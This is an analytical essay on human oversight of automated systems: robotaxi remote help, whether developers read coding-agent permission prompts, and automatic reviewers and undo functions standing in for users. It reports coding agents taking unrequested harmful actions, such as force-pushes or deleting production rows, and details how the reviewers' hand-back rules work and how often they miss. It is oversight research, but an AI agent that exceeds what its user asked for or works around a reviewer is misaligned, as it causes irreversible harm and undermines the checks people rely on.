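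The public evidence about the San Francisco power cut points mainly to poor planning. Waymo normally replied to requests within seconds, so it apparently had enough staff for an ordinary day. Its confirmation checks had also worked during smaller outages. The surge in requests came about five hours after the first signals went dark, but Waymo suspended its service only after the backlog had formed. It later added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about broken signals. If Waymo had deliberately accepted the risk of a long queue, it would have had good reason to install such an alert beforehand.

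However, poor planning and compensation can be related. Managers may not have prepared for a long queue because they thought of a stopped car as safe. Such neglect needn't involve any calculation and would be closer to complacency. The hotline failure in June 2025 makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem. But answering the fire department's calls and answering requests from the cars are different jobs, so a shortage of staff for one doesn't prove a shortage for the other.

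Zoox's letter describes a different policy. The company monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, calls in more people, moves work to another center or makes fewer robotaxis available. This policy limits the fleet to what the staff can support, instead of leaving stopped cars to wait longer when staff are short. The letter gives no figures showing how often Zoox has taken these steps or whether they would work quickly enough in a citywide power cut.

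Monthly records of staffing and requests could help separate the two explanations. If a company improved its fallback and then cut its staff by more than the fall in requests could explain, that would suggest compensation. The number of cars per employee isn't enough on its own. Waymo says its cars need less help per mile than they used to, so each employee can support more of them without making anyone wait longer.

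Waiting times on ordinary days would also help distinguish risk compensation from a failure to plan. Compensation could gradually lengthen waits as stops became safer, while a failure to plan would leave them short until demand surged. The records would need to include the slowest replies, because an average of a few seconds could hide a small share of very long waits. Ordinary waits could also stay short despite compensation if a company kept enough staff for normal days and saved money only on its emergency reserve. Its planning documents might show whether it had considered a large power cut and decided that the extra capacity wasn't worth paying for.

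A California law that took effect in July 2026 offers another way to test whether cost or an inability to plan explains more of the delay in helping stopped robotaxis. It requires operators to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds, but it doesn't cover requests from the cars. If a company answers the phone much faster in the next emergency while its cars wait as long as before, cost is probably the larger cause.

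Researchers can't yet make most of these comparisons. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff help the cars. SFCTA reports that at San Francisco's hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. The city has asked the state regulator to reject confidentiality claims for stopped cars and to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision from September, covers exemptions, permits and airports but has no section on stopped cars or remote staffing.

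## Judging whether people still read a coding agent's permission prompts

Unlike a stopped robotaxi, a waiting coding agent mostly inconveniences the person who hasn't answered it. That person also gains less by not responding than a driver who ignores a takeover request, because the agent does no more work until they answer. They can restart it fastest by approving the request without reading it, and keep it running by turning the prompts off. Neither habit leaves an unanswered request in the log, so a designer has to find out what people approve and how many prompts they still receive.

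### What an idle agent costs

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users can't start a large task and walk away if the agent asks permission for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does most of its work in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access, and it asks the user before doing anything outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative picture of Codex's use inside OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user. If those requests came at random, the agent would get through 50 actions without stopping only about 2% of the time, so someone who starts a task and goes to lunch should expect to find it waiting for approval. With an automatic reviewer, only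 three of the 10,000 actions stopped for the user.

Answering a prompt at once takes much less time than leaving it overnight. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people to approve or refuse each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. They spent 142 seconds on average, or about eight seconds per action. At that pace, 720 prompts would take 96 minutes. A single prompt left waiting for eight hours overnight takes as much time as answering 3,600 promptly.

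The published data come close to measuring the idle pause but don't isolate it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by its user. The median was about 45 seconds, and by January 2026 one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. These times exclude the wait for an answer. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* includes pauses in its figures for Claude Code at other companies, but in the longest runs the agents were often waiting for automated tests or other systems rather than for someone to answer a prompt.

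Some indirect evidence suggests that interruptions matter. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, which uses an automatic reviewer, submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Shorter pauses may explain part of the difference, but these customers may also have been more productive to begin with.

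### What users approve and what they no longer see

Anthropic published most of its figures on prompts when it announced that the automatic reviewer would become the default in Claude Code. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have used it unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise.

| Claude Code users | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 93% | March 2026 |
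| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% | August 2026 |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% | August 2026 |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% | June 2026 |
| Users who had bypassed all checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | June 2026 |
| Interactive sessions that started with checks bypassed | 25% | June 2026 |

Approval rates could be this high even if everybody read every prompt. Suppose one prompt in 500 is dangerous. A user who refuses only the dangerous commands approves 99.8% of prompts, and a user who reads nothing approves 100%. The refusals in Anthropic's data may also have little to do with danger, since people refuse harmless commands they consider a waste of time.

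Between March and August, the share of prompts that people refused fell from 7% to 3%. Growing carelessness or better commands from the agent could explain the drop. The spread of allow rules should have raised the share, because these rules remove routine prompts and leave the unusual ones.

Users accept the plans Claude Code can present before starting a task much less often than they approve permission prompts. Anthropic takes this gap as a sign that people approve commands by reflex. The gap does show that users will object to something that affects the result they want. But a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a command that lists the files in a folder, so some of the gap would exist even if users read every plan and prompt.

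The settings are stronger evidence. An allow rule lets every matching command run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts with the name of a language interpreter, such as Python. The Python rule is hardly narrower, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone with a rule has one that lets the agent do almost anything. The share of users with rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says many users set up such rules for convenience.

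Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI also allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had pre-approved a command that starts another Codex agent with its checks turned off.

People understandably write rules of this kind, since one decision replaces hundreds. But the user makes that decision before seeing the commands it will cover. The 97% figure includes only the prompts that remain after such rules are applied.

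### The experiment with planted commands

To find out what people notice, researchers have to show them something they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what it presented as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it.

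The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers stopped six that the reviewer allowed. The other two numbers in this table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
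| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

If a command had needed approval from both a tester and the reviewer, the share stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Refusals became rarer as sessions went on, from about 17% among testers who met the dangerous command early to about 5% among those who met it after 50 or more prompts. Each tester met only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, the late group would contain a larger share of careless people, and the decline would look steeper than it was for any one person.

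The early figure is more informative than the decline. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command before a long run of prompts could have dulled their attention. Fatigue during the session can explain why the share who did not approve it fell by 12 percentage points, but something else must explain why that share was so low at the start. Professional testers may have already been in the habit of approving prompts after years of dismissing dialog boxes. They may also not have understood the command or seen any reason to care.

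### How much the test environment explains

The testers had good reason to think approval was safe. The project wasn't theirs, and a company that pays a thousand strangers to try its software is unlikely to let them destroy anything valuable. For them, the test environment worked like a dependable fallback. Anyone who reasoned this way was compensating for lower risk, and might have read the same prompt carefully on a work computer. If so, the 13.6% figure could be far too low for real projects.

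Yan's experiment suggests that harmlessness is not the whole explanation. His participants also supervised a simulation that could not touch real accounts, yet those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the ones that went beyond the assigned task. They must have read the prompts to distinguish between these actions, since 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was traveling.

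Several other differences could account for the gap. Yan's 113 participants had no software background, but they read plain descriptions of each action instead of commands. Seven of the 18 actions they saw overstepped the task, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among perhaps dozens of good ones. Yan's participants also had nothing to do but judge the actions, while the prompts interrupted Anthropic's testers as they coded, which is closer to how real programmers encounter them.

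The study's source also matters, because Anthropic published the result to support a change to its own product. In a post about giving outsiders access to its data, Anthropic concedes that labs often publish analyses designed to answer their own questions. The gap between 14% and 89% is much too large to be due to chance, and an outside company recorded the approvals. But Anthropic had already tuned its reviewer to dangers it knew about, so planted commands of the same kinds would make the reviewer look better than it is. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

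Anthropic has some evidence from real projects. In May and June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Some users who approved actions manually let serious harm through even though they were working on their own code, where approval had consequences.

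The two percentages, however, are shares of flagged sessions. Anthropic gives no count of the dangerous commands that users refused, so the percentages don't measure how often people miss danger. People who chose manual approval may also have been doing riskier work. An outside team could resolve much of this uncertainty by planting dangerous commands in developers' ordinary projects, with their employer's consent and a guarantee that the commands would never run.

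### What developers report about themselves

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Almost half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. If the same share of testers had read carefully and caught the planted command, their score would have been near 50%. Either the testers were unusually careless or people read less carefully than they think.

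Many respondents also said they read selectively. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Selective reading is a sensible way to save attention only if people catch such requests, but most testers approved Anthropic's planted commands, which were both dangerous and out of place.

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its requests without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or opening files that contain passwords. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. A code review would miss the damage from some of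 these actions. For example, an agent that reads a password and sends it elsewhere may leave no trace in the code.

Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven action types without careful review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The link may also exist because thorough people both inspect diffs and read prompts carefully.

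Among developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers whose software could injure somebody if it failed also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types. Both results are the opposite of what we would expect if people matched their care to the danger they perceived. Careless developers may have more incidents to know about, though, so the survey can't show that awareness has no effect.

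Both surveys depend on volunteers describing their own behavior. Wu and colleagues also had to discard 380 of 583 submissions, many because people had rushed through the questions.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Experienced users may be supervising by interrupting the agent instead of approving each action. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40%. But interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (stretches of agent work between user messages) among new users to about 9% among experienced ones.

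Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The increase in interruptions is some evidence that users have not simply stopped paying attention, because inattentive users would not interrupt more often.

Still, people mostly interrupt to get the work right. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Preventing harm is not among the five common reasons that Anthropic lists. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

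Watching also protects less than approving does. A prompt holds a command back until the user decides, whereas an interruption usually comes after the agent has started. That is soon enough for a bad edit that the user can reverse, but too late for an email that has been sent. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible, but a user who has given up prompts can't review those actions before they run.

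The experience curve may partly reflect which users stay. It covers people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start. This is plausible because Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers gave varied far more between individuals than between types of task.

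Jellyfish Research found that people were active for at most 30% of the time in 9% of the shorter turns and 83% of the longest. Jellyfish ends a turn when the person next does something, so a long turn is almost bound to contain little human activity. The gap is therefore weak evidence that supervision collapses in long runs.

Less intervention can also be a reasonable response to a better agent. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. It would be more worrying if people gave agents more autonomy and also paid less attention to the prompts that remain. Wu and colleagues found signs of this in 48 of 77 comparisons, where developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more without close review.

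### Separating habituation from risk compensation

An agent that waits for approval doesn't protect against a careless click, so someone who approves a prompt without reading it because the risk seems low must be relying on another safeguard, such as a sandbox or a backup.

Three of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they paid less attention to requests when the agent worked in a controlled environment. In the survey, 82% of respondents were more likely to grant permission in such an environment. This is the clearest sign of risk compensation in the data, though people who grant requests more readily may still read them just as carefully.

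One group in Yan's study wrote standing rules before the simulated day, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They then let 60% of the overreaching actions go ahead, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in the group with rules, participants had personally approved 133. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan didn't test that explanation. He also recruited part of this group later, so the comparison is not fully random.

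A third group decided only on the actions a model had not already cleared. They approved 46% of the overreaching actions, which is too close to 40% to show that the screening made them careless.

The evidence for habituation is more direct. A third of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed admitted to becoming less careful over time, and one interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, says that users stop inspecting approval requests carefully as they accumulate, and that running several agents at once makes this worse. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits habituation, but it also fits complacency, because a tester who has seen fifty harmless commands has some reason to trust the next one.

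The three causes predict different responses to changes that a researcher could make.

| Change | Habituation | Complacency | Risk compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt looks different | People read more for a while | Little change | Little change |
| The agent makes a visible mistake | Little change | People read more | Little change if the mistake was easy to undo |
| People learn that they can undo the agent's changes | Little change | Little change | People read less from the next prompt onward |
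| A command has effects that nobody can undo | People miss it as often as others | People miss it as often as others | People read it more carefully than others |

Existing surveys give mixed evidence on the last row. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey were least likely to wave through requests to read passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and most likely to wave through access to the internet and outside services (36%), even though a backup can't undo a data leak. People who relaxed only where they could undo the damage would not show that pattern. Developers whose agents were more autonomous also didn't report more safeguards in any of 110 comparisons.

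Habituation is therefore the better-supported explanation for why care declines during use. Risk compensation remains a plausible explanation for the testers' low starting point. Anthropic's experiment could have tested it by telling half the testers that they were working on a disposable copy and the other half that their changes would go into a project people use. If the second group refused many more dangerous commands from the outset, compensation would explain part of the 13.6%. About 370 testers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 17% and 10%, so a sample of 1,053 would be more than enough.

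A vendor could look for the same effect in its logs without deceiving anybody. Developers regularly save their work to version control, and for a few minutes afterwards they can reverse almost any change to their files. If the same people approve file changes faster in those minutes than when they have hours of unsaved work, they are probably compensating. If their speed depends only on how many prompts they have answered that day, habituation is the better explanation.

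## Deciding when an automatic reviewer or an undo function may stand in for the user

Anthropic's automatic reviewer stopped far more of the planted commands than its testers did, which is a reason to let it make some decisions for users. The agent could also act without asking and undo its mistakes afterwards. Either method can replace many permission prompts, but neither suits every action.

### What happens to one action in auto mode

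Suppose a user asks Claude Code, running in auto mode, to fix a failing test. According to Anthropic, each action the agent proposes falls into one of three groups.

1. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so the agent does both freely. The user's narrow allow rules, such as one for a code formatter, also still apply. Claude Code suspends broad ones, such as a rule that allows every Python command.
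2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead unchecked, because the user can review them later in version control.
3. The automatic reviewer checks everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. A quick first pass answers only yes or no and errs toward blocking. If it objects, a slower second pass reasons through the case and decides.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both passes together blocked 0.4%.

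When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer route instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands control back to the user, or ends if it is running in a script. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a third-party guide, once the user has control, Claude Code asks them to approve each action, and approving one resets the count.

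Random errors by the reviewer should rarely trigger this hand-back. If the reviewer mistakenly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, an agent would need to attempt about 5,000 of them to reach twenty mistaken blocks. A hand-back therefore usually means that the task requires something the reviewer won't allow, or that the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't. Either gives the user more reason to read the request than an ordinary prompt does.

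Auto mode also reduces requests unrelated to danger. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, it nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. The reviewer can block an action that goes beyond the user's instructions, but it can't find out what the user meant.

### How Claude Code and Codex differ

Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By December, according to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Users who still approve commands manually can switch at a prompt by choosing an option that approves the command and turns on auto mode.

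OpenAI has been slower to change the default. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026) explains that Codex sends approval requests to the user unless the user turns on its reviewer. In August, *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) described a new command-line option for handing approvals to the reviewer, so users still had to opt in at that point. OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives the rules that apply once the reviewer is on.

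| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Yes, for interactive sessions in recent versions | No, as of August 2026 |
| What goes ahead unchecked | Reading, edits inside the project, and whatever narrow rules allow | Anything the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible updates and the results of its actions |
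| What happens after repeated blocks | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, the user gets prompts again | After 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, the agent's current turn ends |
| How the user can overrule a block | By approving a prompt after the hand-back | By approving that exact action for one retry, which the reviewer checks again |

The last two rows matter if the user approves by habit. In Claude Code, one careless click can clear the record of blocks that caused the hand-back. In Codex, the user has to find the blocked action in a list and select it, and the reviewer can still refuse. Codex is therefore better protected against careless approval, although the extra steps slow down attentive users.

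### Whether automatic review reduces harm

The main evidence from real work is Anthropic's comparison of sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The model that graded the sessions scored severity from 0 (a fully reversible change to the user's own workspace) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code). It also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action, again from 0 to 10. The percentages count harm with a severity of 7 or higher, but auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

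Because the study includes only flagged sessions, the result depends on how often the safety systems flag sessions in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 auto-mode sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto-mode ones. Serious harm would appear in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse despite its lower rate of harm among flagged sessions. If the systems flagged both modes equally often, auto mode would be much safer. Anthropic hasn't published the totals needed to tell which mode is safer overall.

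The grader may also have counted some deliberate approvals as unrequested harm. A user who reads a prompt, wants the action and approves it has consented, even without asking for it in advance. If the grader used only the user's instructions, it would have missed this consent, mostly in the manual sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how the grader treated these cases or how often people agreed with its grades.

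In August, Anthropic changed the default on some plans but left Enterprise customers on manual approval for the time being. It could learn more from this rollout by randomly sampling sessions from both groups, before and after the change, and comparing the change in serious harm per 1,000 sessions. Counting everyone on a plan, whichever mode they used, would keep the comparison fair even if users with riskier work chose manual approval.

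An earlier test was less favorable to the reviewer. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the reviewer had missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It could also be higher on new cases, because Anthropic had used these 52 to tune the first pass.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared code history. This mistake is hard to prevent because the dangerous action does serve the user's request.

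Some of the 52 actions are in the collection because an employee refused them, so attentive users do stop some overreaching actions, perhaps including a few the reviewer would have allowed. The test can't show how often they do, because the collection leaves out actions that nobody noticed.

The hand-back rule offers limited protection against these misses. If an agent made three dangerous attempts, and each independently had a 17% chance of getting past the reviewer, there would be a 43% chance that at least one got through. Real attempts aren't independent, though. A reviewer that has misread the user's consent once may misread it again, while an agent that looks for a safer route after the first block may never make a second dangerous attempt.

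Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on how the user would otherwise behave. A user who catches 95% of the dangerous actions they read would have to read about 87% of prompts to do as well as the automatic reviewer. Few people are likely to manage that over hundreds of prompts, but someone making a single change to a production system might. Anthropic similarly describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who have turned all checks off, but arguably a step backward for people who carefully approve every action. Its August announcement still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

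### The requests that still reach the user

Automatic review makes interruptions much rarer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. In the OpenAI snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer denied seven of 10,000 actions. The agent found safer alternatives to four of them and stopped for the user on the other three.

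Neither company has published how quickly users answer the remaining requests or how many go unanswered. Users should become less habituated to requests when they are rare, but they also have a reason to leave the agent unattended. One engineer Vorwerck interviewed started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. At OpenAI's rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions overnight would have about a 26% chance of stopping for its user at least once. Users could therefore take longer to answer on average even if they read each request more carefully.

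The closest measurement of care comes from Yan's simulated assistant. People who judged only the actions that a model hadn't already cleared were no more careful than people who judged every action. But there were only 18 actions, so the people who judged them all had little time to get used to the prompts, and a benefit from fewer prompts might not have shown up.

Even when users think before answering, their answers may add little independent judgment. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyze data with a coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor, and the specialists went along with it 86% of the time. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Both options were defensible, so following the agent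 wasn't a mistake, and the experiment didn't test dangerous actions. But if users defer this readily, they may mostly repeat the agent's own view when it asks them to settle a close call.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, argues that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. It builds on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare cases that need them. The paper adds a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train agents, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which will make users even less careful.

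According to the paper, people may not adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, though critics might expect them to. A search engine leaves the user to evaluate its results, whereas an agent acts and requires the user to authorize each step, often faster than anyone can follow. The paper also argues that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up.

The argument is more convincing for programming than for permission prompts. Someone who stops writing code may lose the knowledge needed to judge it, but someone who approved 97% of prompts probably learned little from clicking. The paper recommends saving people's attention for decisions that need human judgment. An automatic reviewer can help with that if users still understand the work when a decision reaches them.

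### Undoing a mistake instead of preventing it

Sandboxes, version control and backups can protect even a user who approves a bad command without reading it, unlike a fallback that only waits for the user's answer.

OpenAI and Anthropic both rely heavily on sandboxes. In OpenAI's snapshot, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and received no review. If too many routine actions need approval, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox to cover their common tasks instead of making the reviewer more lenient. Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that users have to configure each new capability, and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation.

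Version control restores only work that somebody has saved to it, so Anthropic's reviewer by default blocks commands that would discard unsaved changes. By default, it also blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and the sending of sensitive data to outside services, where a mistake may be irreversible or harm other people.

Some losses can't be reversed. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) gives the examples of an email that an agent should not have read and a market price that competitors have already reacted to.

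They also describe a case in which stopping causes the loss. A user asks an agent to rent an apartment, and the agent pays a holding deposit that the user will lose if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's own agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly ends the process, which protects the user's data but forfeits the deposit. A person might have negotiated, or accepted the loss of privacy to save the money.

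Bhatia and Neuman propose that before a system gives up in such a case, it should show the user a short summary of what it has completed, what it has undone, what is still pending and what can't be reversed. The user could then choose which loss to accept. Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge that the user may be asleep or offline, and they don't claim to have a solution. For tasks with a deadline, a designer can't assume that the user loses only time when an agent waits.

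### Whether cheap recovery makes developers careless

Bhatia and Neuman also warn that recovery can work too well. An agent's estimate of what its user wants is never certain, so its developer has to decide how much confidence to require before the agent acts without asking. Requiring high confidence produces constant questions, which annoy users and train them to approve without reading. If the system can undo failed steps easily, the developer may require less confidence and let the agent guess. The developer gets a smoother product, while somebody else may pay for the extra computing and have to deal with failures that spread. The developer then takes less care even if users behave as before, like a robotaxi company that hires too few remote staff.

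Bhatia and Neuman have no data on this. They present it as a hypothesis and say that nobody has measured the effect.

Developers could reply that reversible mistakes deserve less attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asking the user causes a loss of 1 and a wrong action causes a loss of 100. The agent should then ask unless it is at least 99% confident, because the expected loss from acting at 99% is also 1. If an undo function reduces the loss from a mistake to 5, 80% confidence is enough. The agent will make more mistakes, but the loss from them will be smaller than the loss from asking the questions that would have prevented them. Bhatia and Neuman agree with the principle, since they want the confidence an agent needs to depend mainly on how reversible the action is.

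But the reply assumes that the developer counts the whole loss. If the developer bears only 2 of the 5, it will let the agent act at 50% confidence, where the expected loss from acting is 2.5 and the loss from asking is only 1. The developer must also know how reliable the undo function is. If it fails one time in twenty, and the mistake then causes the full loss of 100, the average loss is 9.75 and the agent should be about 90% confident before acting. A developer who assumes that the undo function never fails will still require only 80%. Mistakes can also happen when a setting chosen for one kind of action, such as file edits, applies to another, such as emails.

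Bhatia and Neuman propose recording every rollback against the agent that caused it, even when the undo worked perfectly, so that developers take account of failures. Aviation safety programs record near misses in much the same way. A heavy penalty for rollbacks could push agents back toward asking the user about everything. Even without a penalty, the records would be useful for checking whether agents make more mistakes after recovery becomes easier.

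Some users already keep irreversible decisions for themselves. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure, and an engineering manager at Garner Health who doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. These examples show that users can separate such decisions from others in practice, but not how many do, because Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product.

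### A checklist for each kind of action

Before removing a permission prompt, a designer should be able to answer these questions about the actions it covers.

1. Can somebody undo the action completely, and have they tried? An untested backup doesn't count.
2. Will anybody notice a mistake in time? A backup kept for seven days won't help with an error discovered on the tenth.
3. Who bears the loss if the undo fails? If it falls on customers, colleagues or strangers, the user's willingness to take the risk isn't enough.
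4. Who still looks at the result? If nobody reads the changes in version control, the fact that they could is little protection.
5. Who answers if the agent hands the decision back, and what does waiting cost until then?

For some common actions, the answers might look like this.

| Action | Can it be undone? | Who bears the loss? | Who should check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a saved file in the project | Yes, from version control | The user | The user, when reading the changes later |
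| Running a test in a disposable sandbox with no network access | Yes, by discarding the sandbox | The user | Nobody, unless the result looks wrong |
| Installing a new package on the user's computer | Partly | The user, and perhaps the employer | The automatic reviewer |
| Discarding unsaved work | No | The user | The user, beforehand |
| Sending a message | No | The sender and the recipient | The user, beforehand |
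| Deleting rows from a production database | Only with a recent backup that works | Customers and the company | The automatic reviewer and a person who knows the system, both beforehand |

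## Measuring whether responses are fading in a working system

After a designer decides which requests should still reach a person, someone has to check that people keep answering them. A drop in the response rate is easy to miss because a good fallback makes each unanswered request look harmless.

### What to log

For every request, the log should record:

1. when and why the system sent it, and whether the fallback covers it
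2. the time budget
3. how it ended: somebody answered in time, somebody answered after the fallback had begun, the fallback ran to its end, or the system solved the problem itself and withdrew the request
4. when it ended, and any harm or delay that followed
5. how many other tasks the person had open, and how long they had been working
6. which version of the fallback was running, and what the operator had told the person about it

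The system should log each request when it sends it, not when somebody responds. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) had no such record to use because drivers using Level 2 systems often step in without any request, so it measured from the moment the automation disengaged. That method captures drivers who act but misses those who should have acted and didn't.

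The operator also has to define what counts as a response. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that some researchers measure the time until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others measure the time until the first deliberate input, usually more than 2 degrees of steering or 10% of brake pedal travel. The time drivers need to get their hands on the wheel hardly varies between situations, so an operator who records only that time could miss a real slowdown.

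Longer time budgets also lead to slower takeovers, according to the same review. An operator who improves the fallback and lengthens the budget in the same update will therefore see slower answers even if nobody is relying on the fallback. Only requests with the same budget are comparable. For robotaxis and coding agents that wait indefinitely, the operator should apply the same deadline every month, such as ten minutes.

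### Why the average of answered requests misleads

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system sends 200 requests a month and gives people 60 seconds to answer each.

| | First month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered in time | 180 | 120 |
| Response rate | 90% | 60% |
| Average time of answered requests | 24 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Average with unanswered requests counted at 60 seconds | 27.6 seconds | 36 seconds |

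The fallback cuts off the slowest responses, so they never enter the average response time for answered requests. A manager who sees only that average will conclude that people have become faster, even though four times as many requests go unanswered.

Statisticians call this censoring. The operator knows only that each unanswered request would have taken more than 60 seconds to answer. Counting each one as 60 seconds gives an average of (120 × 20 + 80 × 60) / 200 = 36 seconds for the later month. The true average would be higher, but 36 can fairly be compared with 27.6.

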